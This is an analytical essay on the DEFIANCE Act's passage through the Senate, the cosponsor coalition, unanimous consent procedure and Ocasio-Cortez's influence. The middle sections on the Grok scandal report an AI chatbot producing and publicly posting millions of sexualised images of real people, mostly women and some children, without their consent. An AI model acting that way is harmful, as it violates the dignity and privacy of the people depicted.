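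Her account of the House had changed by the summer. On 30 July 2026 she told *The Majority Report*, a left-wing talk show, that dislike of her was holding up the bill. DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, quotes her saying that Congress should not leave abusers free "because you just don't like a girl". If she is right, the fame that brings the bill attention also makes some Republicans less willing to pass it. She has an obvious interest in that explanation, which blames her opponents and assumes her own importance.

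### Was it "introduced by Ocasio-Cortez"?

The Senate passed S. 1837, which Durbin introduced. Ocasio-Cortez introduced and leads the companion bill in the House. The Independent's report on the Senate vote wrongly said that the bill the Senate passed "was introduced by" Ocasio-Cortez, and offered this as part of the evidence for her growing influence.

The mistake matters more for judging Ocasio-Cortez's power than for understanding what the law would do. A bill that starts in the House normally reaches the Senate only after the House has passed it, so if the Senate had passed her bill, she would already have got it through a Republican House, which she had not. Durbin probably added to the confusion by mistakenly saying that her measure had passed the House.

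There is a strong case for crediting Durbin with the Senate's vote. He introduced the bill first in 2024, when he chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and he sponsored both versions that passed. He worked on a substitute text with a Republican, argued with Lummis when she objected, and made the request that succeeded in January 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage of His Bipartisan Bill* calls the 2024 version his in its title, and the Office of Sen. Dick Durbin's *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images* calls the 2026 version "his".

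Graham also has a claim to credit for the bill. He was its Republican co-lead in the Senate in both Congresses until his death in July 2026, when Ocasio-Cortez praised his work on it despite having disagreed with him about almost everything else, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026).

The best evidence for crediting Ocasio-Cortez comes from Durbin, because politicians have more reason to claim credit than to give it away. He told the Senate in January 2026 that he was "proud to partner" with her, and after the bill passed he thanked her for "her leadership on this issue and her bravery". His office's statement that day listed her with Durbin, Graham and Lee as the bill's four champions. He also drew some of the most personal material in both speeches from her account of being a target.

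Durbin thanked Ocasio-Cortez, but thanking a colleague from the other chamber is routine courtesy. The only specifics he gave were that she had introduced the House bill with cosponsors from both parties and had spoken publicly about what happened to her. According to the Congressional Record, he also called her "a person I don't know well on a personal basis", though he added that he had seen her work. His office left that remark out when it quoted the passage in its press release, so he may well have improvised it. The two probably handled the joint bill through their staff, which members can do without knowing each other well. Still, the remark would be odd if she had been central to winning over the Senate.

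Durbin and his Republican partners therefore deserve most of the credit for the Senate's passage of the bill, to which Ocasio-Cortez contributed mainly her testimony and the attention she brought. She has a much better claim to credit for the House campaign, which she and Lee have led. She would deserve more credit for the Senate vote if there were evidence that she had persuaded a reluctant senator, but Durbin didn't mention any such persuasion in his speeches of June 2024 and January 2026.

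## Who supports the bill, and why

By February 2026, Ocasio-Cortez and Lee had collected 53 cosponsors for the House bill, 27 Democrats and 26 Republicans. Its supporters outside Congress include groups that work against sexual violence, digital-rights campaigners, a think tank that usually resists new technology regulation, and OpenAI. They want different things from the bill, and some would probably withdraw their support if it threatened the companies that host the images.

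### How bipartisan the bill is

Sponsors can call a bill "bipartisan" when only one member of the other party has signed on. The word means more if the parties sign on in similar numbers, and more still if both vote for the bill, since a recorded vote is harder to disown than a signature. In practice, the most valuable support comes from the leaders who decide which bills get a vote.

The DEFIANCE Act had several Republican supporters from its first day in this Congress. The list of sponsors from U.S. Congress has six Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez, and six Republicans. The Lobby News gives the date each later cosponsor signed, so readers can track the party balance as the list grew.

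| Date | Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| 25 June 2025 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| 23 January 2026 | 25 | 23 |
| February 2026 | 28 | 26 |

Until mid-January, new cosponsors signed only in pairs, one from each party on the same day. Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, signed on 8 January with Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, and the next day Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey signed with Nicole Malliotakis of New York. Sponsors sometimes ask members to join in pairs to make a bill look balanced, and that is almost certainly what happened here. The even split therefore partly reflects how Ocasio-Cortez and Lee ran the campaign. It doesn't show that the parties are equally keen, because some Democrats may have been waiting for a Republican partner. But the sponsors still had to find 26 Republicans willing to cosponsor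 a bill led by Ocasio-Cortez.

The bill's Republican supporters come from different parts of the party. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Mike Lawler of New York hold competitive seats, where a bill against deepfake abuse is easy to promote to voters. Anna Paulina Luna and Greg Steube of Florida are much more conservative.

The bill's 53 cosponsors are a modest total, about one in eight of each party's House members. One of them is Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for Washington, D.C., who can't vote on final passage. Legisletter's *H.R. 3562*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, also lists other crime bills in the same Congress. A bill on organised retail theft has 206 cosponsors and has left committee, while a ban on assault weapons has 185 and has not, so a long list evidently isn't enough to move a bill. Support for the DEFIANCE Act is also thin on the House Judiciary Committee,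 where the bill is waiting. By Legisletter's count, eight of the committee's 42 members have signed, five Democrats and three Republicans.

Growth in the number of cosponsors slowed sharply after the winter, and Legisletter noted that nobody had joined for 139 days. In July 2026 Politico put the number at nearly 60, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), so either a few more members had signed or Politico was rounding up.

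The Senate list is shorter and leans Democratic. Martin Heinrich's office named eight cosponsors of Durbin's bill in *Heinrich Advances Legislation to Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Graham, Hawley and Mike Lee of Utah are Republicans. Heinrich, Klobuchar, Peter Welch and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, are Democrats, and Angus King is an independent who caucuses with them.

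Republican leaders have not backed the bill as firmly, although Speaker Johnson and the House Judiciary chairman, Jim Jordan, have both praised it. No member of either chamber has had to cast a recorded vote on it. This does not amount to opposition, and Semblen, which classifies members only by their own words, found eight in favour, none against and 525 not on record. Its method ignores cosponsorship, so it understates support, but most members of Congress still seem to have had no reason to comment on the bill.

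### What the members want from it

Durbin introduced the first version in January 2024, the day before he chaired a Judiciary Committee hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. At the hearing, Graham told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had blood on his hands. Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to the families in the room, and he did. The three senators disagreed about most of what Congress does, but they all believed that technology companies had harmed children and escaped the consequences.

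That belief explains their alliance better than it explains the bill's text, which targets people who make and share forgeries. Speaking about the bill itself in 2024, Hawley argued that innocent people, famous or not, have a right to defend their reputations in court. Ocasio-Cortez gave nearly the same reason that year in a statement later quoted by The Western Journal, a conservative news site. She said the bill would let victims "finally defend their reputations".

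Klobuchar, a former prosecutor, led the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. In her view, the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue, in addition to the prosecutions that the earlier law allows. Heinrich's office emphasised how long the damage lasts, since victims worry that family, friends and employers will find the images years later.

Laurel Lee, a former federal prosecutor and judge, mostly talks about procedure. Mollenkamp, in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*, reported her arguments for two of the bill's provisions. Lee said the ten-year deadline would help "victims who might not discover this abuse right away", and pseudonyms would spare people further trauma "simply for seeking justice". She also said "extensive work" had dealt with any First Amendment problem. These are good arguments to put to a Republican who dislikes deepfakes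 but worries about lawsuits and free speech.

Ocasio-Cortez focuses more on women. In the transcript from her office, she says that 90% of pornographic deepfakes target women and that victims lose their jobs. She also accuses corporations of "finding new ways to profit" from deepfakes, although her bill does little about those profits unless a company is itself a defendant.

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has cosponsored the bill since the first day. She probably has personal reasons too. She has said publicly that she is a rape survivor, and in a House speech in February 2025 she accused several men of sexual abuse that included secretly filming her and other women. The men deny it. Mace stood with Ocasio-Cortez at the January press conference, as did Sarah McBride of Delaware, the first openly transgender member of Congress. Mace had tried to bar McBride from the women's bathrooms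 at the Capitol fourteen months earlier.

Members with such different aims can all sign the same text, but they might not agree on how to change it. A senator who cares mainly about children could accept a bill limited to victims under 18, which would exclude most of the women Ocasio-Cortez talks about. A senator who mainly wants to punish technology companies would want to add them as defendants, which Lee has promised her colleagues the bill does not do. The Senate has already passed a text that all of them accept, which is a good reason for the House not to change it.

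### Paris Hilton, Francesca Mani and the January press conference

Supporters held their largest public event on 22 January 2026. The members who attended included Mace, McBride, Luna and Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat on the left of her party. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, also attended and signed on to the bill the same day.

She was one of eleven members who signed that day. Of the 53 cosponsors, 34 joined between 8 and 23 January, 24 of them in the week of the press conference. Events other than Hilton's involvement could also explain the rise. The Grok scandal had begun in late December, and on the day of the press conference the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, published an estimate of its scale. Mollenkamp reported the estimate as about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. The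 Senate vote had also just put the bill in the news. Eight members signed on or before the day of that vote, so the rise began before the press conference, though the event probably gave the sponsors a useful deadline for collecting names.

Hilton brought a story that no member of Congress had to defend and an audience that doesn't follow Congress. She said at the press conference that deepfakes are about power and using a person's likeness to "humiliate, silence, and strip them of their dignity". She also said she wanted to protect her young daughter. Her remarks combined Ocasio-Cortez's argument with the argument about children, which makes her a useful speaker for both parties.

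Paris Hilton had earlier lobbied Congress about abuse in residential programmes for troubled teenagers, one of which she had attended. Her campaign helped produce a law that passed in December 2024, in the last weeks of that Congress. CBS News reported that she returned to lobby for the DEFIANCE Act in November 2026, again near the end of a Congress.

Francesca Mani, by then 17, made the most practical case for the bill. She said that after classmates made deepfakes of her, school administrators told her nobody could be held accountable because no law existed, and she replied, "I will bring you a law." She wanted financial damages because they add "consequences that hit where it hurts", and she said self-preservation should deter people who have no ethics.

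This deterrence argument is weaker for teenagers, few of whom could pay. But a parent who learns that a son could owe $150,000 might watch his phone use more closely, and a school would find it harder to tell a girl that nothing can be done.

### Outside groups that seldom agree

The Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) has worked on the bill longest and has claimed more credit for writing it over time. In 2024 it said it had worked with victims and Congress on the text, but its *DEFIANCE Act Gains Momentum Following Press Conference* (2026) describes the bill as "authored by the SVPA" in collaboration with members and survivors. The SVPA's founder, Martone, is a survivor of deepfake abuse and says survivors were told for years that they had no path to justice.

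The association also argues that the bill should pass quickly because an executive order from the Trump administration has undermined state AI laws, leaving victims in need of a strong federal remedy. This argument has some force for people in states with weak laws, though the DEFIANCE Act would leave equally protective state laws in place. In the same statement, the association treats a roundtable of the White House AI task force, where survivors discussed the bill, as a sign of the administration's support, although hosting a discussion does not amount to an endorsement.

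According to Semblen's summary, RAINN, the largest American organisation working against sexual violence, supports the bill because it would give survivors real power over offenders. Support from the technology policy field is more surprising.

Fight for the Future and ITIF both support the DEFIANCE Act, although they spent years on opposite sides of the dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Fight for the Future campaigns against large technology companies, several of which fund ITIF. The Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version of the bill. In November 2026 OpenAI called the bill smart legislation and said the House should pass it, according to Semblen, which cites a CNBC report.

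OpenAI has endorsed the bill, although it sells software that makes images. The bill probably poses little legal risk to the company, because a victim would struggle to prove that it acted knowingly, especially if it had tried to block requests for sexual deepfakes. The endorsement also lets OpenAI distinguish itself from xAI, the maker of Grok.

The industry doesn't seem to have fought the House bill very hard either. Legisletter lists one organisation lobbying on it, Verizon, with four filings. Lobbying disclosures needn't state a company's position, so Verizon may be for or against the bill. If Meta or Google saw H.R. 3562 as a serious threat, I would expect them to be listed too.

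### What the agreement costs

All these groups can support the bill because it lets victims sue individuals and leaves Section 230 unchanged. Digital-rights groups oppose making platforms liable because it encourages platforms to delete lawful speech, and companies oppose it because it costs them money. Both problems are smaller when a victim sues the person who made the image.

A tougher bill might well have died in the Senate. Lummis stopped even the DEFIANCE Act in June 2024 because she was worried about platforms. Schumer complained the next day that "only one member" had stood in the way (Axios, 2024). More senators would surely have objected to a bill that openly removed the platforms' immunity.

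Graham had already tried that route. His EARN IT Act would have removed Section 230 protection from platforms in cases about child sexual abuse material. The Judiciary Committee approved versions of it in 2020, 2022 and 2023 without a dissenting vote, but the full Senate never voted on any of them. The Center for Democracy & Technology was among the bill's opponents. The comparison isn't exact, because many critics of the EARN IT Act were worried about encryption, which the DEFIANCE Act doesn't affect. Still, the bill's failure suggests that members of both parties have found it much easier to express hostility to technology companies at hearings than to turn it into law.

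The compromise leaves victims with a narrower right to sue. The Grok scandal led many members to support the bill, and it concerned one company's product, which made millions of images. Yet a woman shown in one of those images would usually have to find and sue the user who requested it. I think the sponsors were still right to accept the compromise, because a narrow right to sue helps her more than a broad one that never passes. Someone who thinks Congress will act on this subject only once could reasonably disagree.

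### How long the coalition can last

Ocasio-Cortez credited Graham with securing support from both parties, according to *AOC offers rare praise to late Sen Graham* (Cirrone, 2026). Graham died unexpectedly on 11 July 2026 (OSV News, 2026). Two days later, the governor of South Carolina chose Graham's sister, Darline Graham Nordone, to serve the rest of his term, according to *South Carolina governor picks Graham's sister to serve out his term* (Roll Call, 2026).

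Durbin is leaving too. He announced in April 2025 that he would not run again, and his term ends on 3 January 2027, the day the bill lapses. Neither loss matters if the House passes S. 1837 unchanged before then, because the Senate has already passed it. If the House amends the bill, it has to go back to the Senate, where any member could object and Graham is no longer there to talk to Republicans.

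In the next Congress, the Senate bill would need two new leaders. The obvious candidates are Republicans Hawley and Mike Lee and Democrat Heinrich, since none of their seats was up for election in 2026. Like the bill's sponsor, Lummis chose not to run again. Her departure would help supporters because she is the only senator who has publicly blocked the bill.

The House partnership is in better shape. Laurel Lee won re-election on 3 November 2026 (Meszaros, *Hernando County election results*, 2026), as did Luna (Associated Press, *Republican Anna Luna wins reelection to U.S. House*, 2026), and both will return in January. Lee's commitment has also survived a difficult year. In January 2026 she was "very optimistic" that the Judiciary Committee would soon consider the bill. By July, when Politico reported that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory, she spoke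 of "growing concern" and said this should not prevent a vote "on any level". She would have had little reason to say that about her own party's leaders if she had cosponsored the bill only for show.

Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It* describes the same standoff in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet unsympathetic to Ocasio-Cortez. The article treats Republican support for the bill as real, which suggests that a Republican can still back it without much risk from the party's own media.

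If the bill lapses, its cosponsors' signatures lapse with it. Some cosponsors won't be in the next Congress to sign again, including Democrats Nydia Velázquez, Dwight Evans and Bonnie Watson Coleman, who had announced their retirements before the election. Semblen counts 121 members-elect across the two chambers who are not yet in Congress and has found no statement about the bill from any of them.

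## What passing the Senate by unanimous consent shows

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent in January 2026. Under this procedure, which the Senate uses to pass most measures, a bill passes without a vote if no senator objects. Its passage is therefore better evidence that no senator badly wanted to stop the bill than that many senators wanted it.

### How the Senate passes a bill without a vote

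Most of the work of passing a bill by unanimous consent happens before anyone speaks in the chamber. *Disposition of Measures in the Senate without a Roll Call Vote* (Heitshusen and Rybicki, 2010), a Congressional Research Service memo, describes the process. A bill's sponsor or a committee leader typically asks the party leaders to put the bill on the "hotline", an automated system that leaves a recorded message in every senator's office. The message says that the leader would like to pass the bill by unanimous consent and asks any office that objects to contact its party's cloakroom, the staff office beside the chamber. If no office objects, the leaders treat the bill as "cleared". They therefore treat an office that ignored the message the same as one that studied the bill and supported it.

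Sponsors and their staff also use this stage to talk to colleagues who have doubts and, if necessary, change the text. These conversations are private, and Heitshusen and Rybicki warn that their extent "cannot be quantified".

The majority leader, or someone acting for him, then usually asks the Senate to take up the bill and pass it. The senator presiding asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the bill passed "without objection". This can take less than a minute. The clerk records no votes, and most senators are usually not in the chamber.

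A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent. The majority leader can still move to take up the bill, but opponents can filibuster that motion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* explains. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes and often several days, and leaders seldom spend that much time on a minor bill. So in practice, one determined senator can stop most bills of this kind, as Lummis did to the DEFIANCE Act in June 2024.

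Senators also use unanimous consent for trivial business. On 25 May 2021, they accepted 18 such requests, including one to print some letters in the Congressional Record. *Note 23. Unanimous Consent in the Senate, Part I*, by stevesnotes, describes that day as fairly typical.

### The floor action on 13 January 2026

Durbin, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, spoke after a Republican who had accused Minnesota's Democrats of tolerating fraud. He said moments when senators agree on something important were now "few and far between", and that it would be "miraculous" if the bill passed both chambers.

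He spent part of his speech on children, citing a high school in McHenry County, Illinois, where at least 22 students learned in March 2024 that deepfakes of them were circulating online. One of the deepfakes was made from a photograph of two girls at the school prom. He also cited a survey in which 85% of Republicans and Democrats supported "this measure". He introduced the survey as evidence that Americans want to prohibit these images, but the bill would not prohibit them.

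He then made two requests, which the Congressional Record prints in full. He first asked the Senate to discharge the Judiciary Committee and take up the bill immediately. The clerk read the title, and nobody objected. His second request was to consider the bill read a third time and passed, and to set aside any motion to reconsider, which prevents senators from reopening the question later. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican who was presiding, answered, "Without objection, it is so ordered," and S. 1837 passed without amendment.

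No other senator spoke about the bill. Graham could not be there, and the next speaker, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, spoke about the cost of health insurance. The Record doesn't show whether the party leaders had cleared the bill beforehand, but they almost certainly had, because Durbin belonged to the minority party and Sheehy could have objected from the chair if any Republican colleague had asked him to.

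The Senate held one recorded vote that day, on a resolution to overturn a Trump administration rule on health insurance. The resolution failed 47 to 52, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, January 13, 2026* (2026). Voters can look up how 99 senators voted on the insurance rule, but there is no such record for the DEFIANCE Act.

### Grok and the timing of the vote

The bill had been in committee for almost eight months when Durbin made his request. He most likely succeeded that week because of the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account.

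*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), gives the best estimate of the scale. They found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

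The Center for Countering Digital Hate's higher estimate, about 3 million images over eleven days, also covers men and children. It is based on a random sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Only 101 were sexualised images of children. Scaling that up gives the widely quoted figure of 23,000, but with so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

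Neither estimate shows how many people could have sued under the DEFIANCE Act. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, most of which would fall outside the bill's definition of "intimate", and neither team measured consent. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Almost all were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. The replies included ordinary questions as well as requests for images, but the pattern makes it unlikely that most of the people in the pictures had agreed. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images Bouchaud examined, so most of the victims were probably not famous.

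The two largest estimates appeared on 22 January, nine days after the Senate passed the bill, so they can't have influenced its passage. Senators could already have seen Bouchaud's finding that 53% of 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. They could also have seen a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), of about 6,700 sexualised or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours. That is about 160,000 in a day, close to the daily average of 200,000 that the Times estimate implies. Durbin gave no figure for Grok and referred only to "recent reporting".

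Other governments acted before the Senate. By 6 January, Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action from X and the European Union's executive had denounced Grok, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia then became the first countries to block the chatbot. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

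These inquiries have been slow. Ofcom's investigation was still open in October, when its case page was last updated (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), although Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed the ban. She argues that existing law already required X to assess the risks of Grok, which none of its three annual risk reports mentioned.

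X limited image generation through Grok's account to some paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, the day after the Senate passed the bill, X blocked requests to that account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. It also announced geoblocking to stop users from making such images in places where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The Senate should not get credit for these changes, because Ofcom had opened its case on 12 January and could fine X, while the Senate's bill was not yet law.

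Conger and colleagues reported that after the restrictions, Grok's account mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards, and that users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI images still on the platform.

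The use of Grok to digitally undress people on X better explains when the Senate acted than why the bill passed. The Senate had already passed an earlier version in July 2024, long before Grok could be used this way.

### Whether the Senate "rarely" passes bills this way

The Senate often passes legislation by unanimous consent. Garcia wrongly called this "something it rarely does" at the start of *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*, the Independent article that presented the DEFIANCE Act as a sign of Ocasio-Cortez's influence. According to figures compiled by Heitshusen and Rybicki, the Senate approved 11,218 measures between 1989 and 2008 and held a roll call on only 717 of them. In every Congress of that period, at least 90% of measures passed without one.

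Besides being old, those figures combine unanimous consent with voice votes and include resolutions that can't become law, such as those honouring a person or an anniversary, which rarely get a roll call. The 90% figure may therefore exaggerate how often real legislation passes this way, but not by much. The Congress of 2007–08 enacted 460 public laws, and the Senate held 59 roll calls on the initial passage of anything, so at least 401 of those laws must have first passed the Senate without a roll call.

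The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2017 that the Senate "regularly" passes noncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, including bills it has just taken from a committee. Brestovansky (2026) reported in *CONGRESS WATCH* that seven weeks after the DEFIANCE Act passed, the House and Senate together approved more than a dozen bills in a single week without objection or debate. One of them was about training Labor Department staff to detect human trafficking.

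Durbin made a similar remark that is easier to defend. After the bill passed, he said it felt good to see the Senate "actually passing legislation", and added, "It is rare." He meant that the Senate rarely passes any bill. Most bills die in committee, so getting one through the Senate is an achievement for its sponsors, even if the procedure shows little about the other senators.

Bills also commonly pass the Senate and go no further. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) tracked the Senate bills that got past the committee stage in 2017–18, when Republicans controlled both chambers, as they do now. It found that 24% became law on their own, while 20% passed the Senate but never became law. Most of the rest died in the Senate, and 7% became law as part of other bills. Excluding that 7%, nearly half the bills that passed the Senate failed afterwards.

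### July 2024 and January 2026

The first DEFIANCE Act was one of the bills that failed after passing the Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, brought it to the floor in July 2024, according to the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, but the House never took it up. The Senate passed that version by voice vote rather than unanimous consent, but the difference hardly matters because the Senate formally treats passage "without objection" as equivalent to a voice vote.

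In 2026, Lummis let the bill pass without a public fight, and the Senate didn't need to replace the text as it had the first time. The House also had almost a year to act, compared with just over five months in 2024.

The most informative change was in control of the Senate, which Democrats held in 2024 and Republicans held in 2026. The bill has therefore passed under the leaders of both parties. If Senate Republicans had wanted to deny Democrats a success on this subject, they could easily have done so in private by telling their leader's staff that they objected.

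Otherwise, the second passage shows less than it might seem to. A senator who had accepted the bill once had little reason to fight it eighteen months later, and opposing it during the Grok scandal would have been embarrassing. The bill also faced the same obstacle in the House, which Republicans still controlled with Johnson as Speaker. Garcia said the vote would have been more encouraging if the previous bill had not died there.

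### Not objecting and supporting

Newspapers and politicians, including the Washington Examiner and Durbin, say the bill passed "unanimously". That is accurate because no senator objected, but it doesn't show that all 100 supported the bill. Only nine had put their names to it, Durbin and the eight cosponsors that Martin Heinrich's office listed. The other 91 may have liked it, not cared, or never read it. Some may have had doubts but not wanted to explain to voters why they had stopped a bill for victims of sexual abuse. A senator who expected the House to ignore the bill had even less reason to object.

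Still, unanimous consent is a demanding test of whether a bill has determined opponents, because any one senator can block it. A bill that wins a roll call by 60 to 40 has more proven supporters than the DEFIANCE Act, but it may also have forty strong opponents. No senator was willing to stop the DEFIANCE Act, which is a real accomplishment for a proposal that creates new lawsuits and touches on free speech and technology companies. This suggests that the sponsors had written a moderate text and dealt with the most important objections.

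Passage by unanimous consent doesn't show that the bill's sponsors could overcome strong opposition. The best evidence of that would be a roll call in which senators voted for the bill against the wishes of their party leaders or an important industry. Cosponsorship is stronger evidence than unanimous consent but weaker than such a vote. Durbin's three Republican cosponsors show that he could find support in the other party, but not that he could have found the dozen or more Republicans he would have needed to overcome a filibuster.

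The persuasion behind the Senate's consent happened mostly in private, so outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts. In July 2026, Ocasio-Cortez credited both Graham and Hawley with winning support from both parties, Fox News reported. Her account is plausible, because a Republican office with doubts about a Democrat's bill would be more likely to listen to another Republican.

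## Does the bill show growing influence among Democrats?

In an analysis for The Independent the week of the January 2026 Senate vote, Eric Garcia argued that Ocasio-Cortez, once dismissed in Congress as a firebrand, had become "a power broker". The DEFIANCE Act was his newest piece of evidence and is probably his weakest, but some of his other evidence holds up well.

### What The Independent argued

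Much of Garcia's article is about the bill's poor prospects in the House. Speaker Johnson told him he was "certainly in favor of it" but didn't promise a vote, saying, "We've got to find the vote tally". Garcia also noted that Elon Musk had just promised to support Republicans in the 2026 elections, and that the Pentagon had announced in December that it would add Grok to its "AI arsenal". He didn't claim that either fact would stop the bill, but a reader could easily infer that Republican leaders had reasons not to embarrass Musk.

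Garcia began his account of Ocasio-Cortez's influence with House Democrats' refusal to make her their leader on the Oversight Committee near the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Since then, he wrote, she had gained a seat on a more powerful committee, helped Zohran Mamdani win the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, earned praise from Kamala Harris and raised money for moderates. She had also become one of the party's main voices against Donald Trump's immigration crackdown. He called the bill "the latest sign" in this series, so it is only part of his case.

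The line under the headline refers to her growing influence "within the Democratic caucus", while the article itself refers only to "a legislative body", which could mean the House or all of Congress. The claim about the caucus is easier to test, because House Democrats vote on who gets which posts and the vote totals usually leak.

### Four kinds of influence

"Influence" can mean several abilities, and a politician may have some without the others. Mamdani can sway a congressional primary but has no vote in Congress, while a committee chair few voters have heard of may get several bills enacted in one term.

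| Kind of influence | What it means | Evidence in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Passing laws | Getting her proposals enacted, under her name or in someone else's bill | The Senate's passage of the DEFIANCE Act |
| Standing inside the caucus | House Democrats give her posts and follow her lead | Her seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Swaying elections | Her endorsement, money or campaigning changes who wins | Mamdani's victory; fundraising for moderates |
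| Shaping the party's message | Other Democrats adopt her arguments and wording | The national party's use of her remarks on immigration |

Harris's praise doesn't fit neatly into any row. It is evidence of reputation, which may lead to all four.

Laid out as premises, the argument about the bill runs like this:

1. Getting the DEFIANCE Act through the Senate was a notable achievement.
2. Ocasio-Cortez deserves much of the credit for it.
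3. She could do it because of her standing among Democrats, so the bill's success reflects that standing.
4. Her other gains point the same way.

Garcia doesn't state the argument this formally, and he needs the bill only to lend some support to the case that Ocasio-Cortez's influence is growing, not to prove it. But even that depends on a link between the Senate's action and her standing among Democrats. Without that link, the bill is mostly evidence about Durbin, Republican senators and Grok.

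### Was it an achievement, and was it hers?

The Senate passes most measures without a recorded vote, but any senator could have stopped this one. Its passage seems a real but modest achievement, and slightly less of one because the Senate had already passed the bill once before.

The credit is harder to defend, since the bill that passed was Durbin's. A defender of Garcia could answer that a campaign in two chambers is a joint effort and that her testimony earns her a share of the credit, but that doesn't mean she got the bill through the Senate.

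### How she scores as a lawmaker

The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group run by the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, scores every member of Congress on this kind of influence after each two-year term. According to its *Methodology*, the center tracks the bills each member sponsors through five stages: introduction, committee action, floor action, passage in the member's own chamber, and enactment. A substantive bill counts five times as much as a commemorative one, such as a bill to rename a building, and ten times as much if it is also significant. The center judges significance mainly by press coverage. It combines the member's share of the chamber's activity at each stage into a single score, scaled so that the average is 1.

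The Senate's passage of S. 1837 adds nothing to Ocasio-Cortez's Legislative Effectiveness Score, because Durbin sponsored it. Her own bill, H.R. 3562, has only been introduced. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) reports that House members introduced nearly 23 bills each on average in 2023–25. At that rate, one more bill that never leaves committee adds one or two hundredths of a point to a member's score. A bill that becomes law adds far more, because the House produced fewer than one law for every two members.

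She might still get most of that credit if the House passed Durbin's bill. Since 2021, the Center for Effective Lawmaking has also credited members when a substantial part of a bill they sponsored becomes law as part of another member's bill.

Ocasio-Cortez's legislative record in her first term was poor. She ranked 230th of 240 House Democrats in effectiveness, according to the Washington Examiner's *AOC and Pelosi rank among least effective Democrats in Congress*. She introduced 21 substantive bills, and none received any action in committee. But Nancy Pelosi ranked 237th while she was Speaker and decided which bills the House voted on, so a low ranking doesn't show that Ocasio-Cortez had no power.

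This is because the score measures only what happens to a member's own bills. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the score leaves out leading a party, blocking opponents' proposals and working behind the scenes for other people's bills. Any help Ocasio-Cortez gave Durbin's version therefore wouldn't count toward her score.

In the 2023–25 term, when the DEFIANCE Act was first introduced, Ocasio-Cortez was outside the top ten House Democrats. Eleanor Holmes Norton, who ranked tenth, scored 1.51, while members of the minority party averaged 0.55. Joaquin Castro of Texas ranked first, at 4.70. None of his bills became law on its own, but ten had much of their text included in other laws, so a Democrat in the minority could get a lot enacted without much public attention.

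Ocasio-Cortez did lead House Democrats on one subject that term, energy, according to a separate set of scores by policy area in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, November 2025). She scored 5.3, against an average of 1. But of the 21 Democrats who led or nearly tied for the lead in a policy area, only the leader on welfare scored lower, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce, scored 33.9 on energy. Volden and Wiseman also caution that a high score in one area can result from very little lawmaking by anyone.

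Scores for the current Congress can't be calculated until it ends in January 2027, so this evidence only describes her position before her influence is supposed to have grown. It suggests that she had improved on her first term in at least one area but was not among her party's most productive lawmakers.

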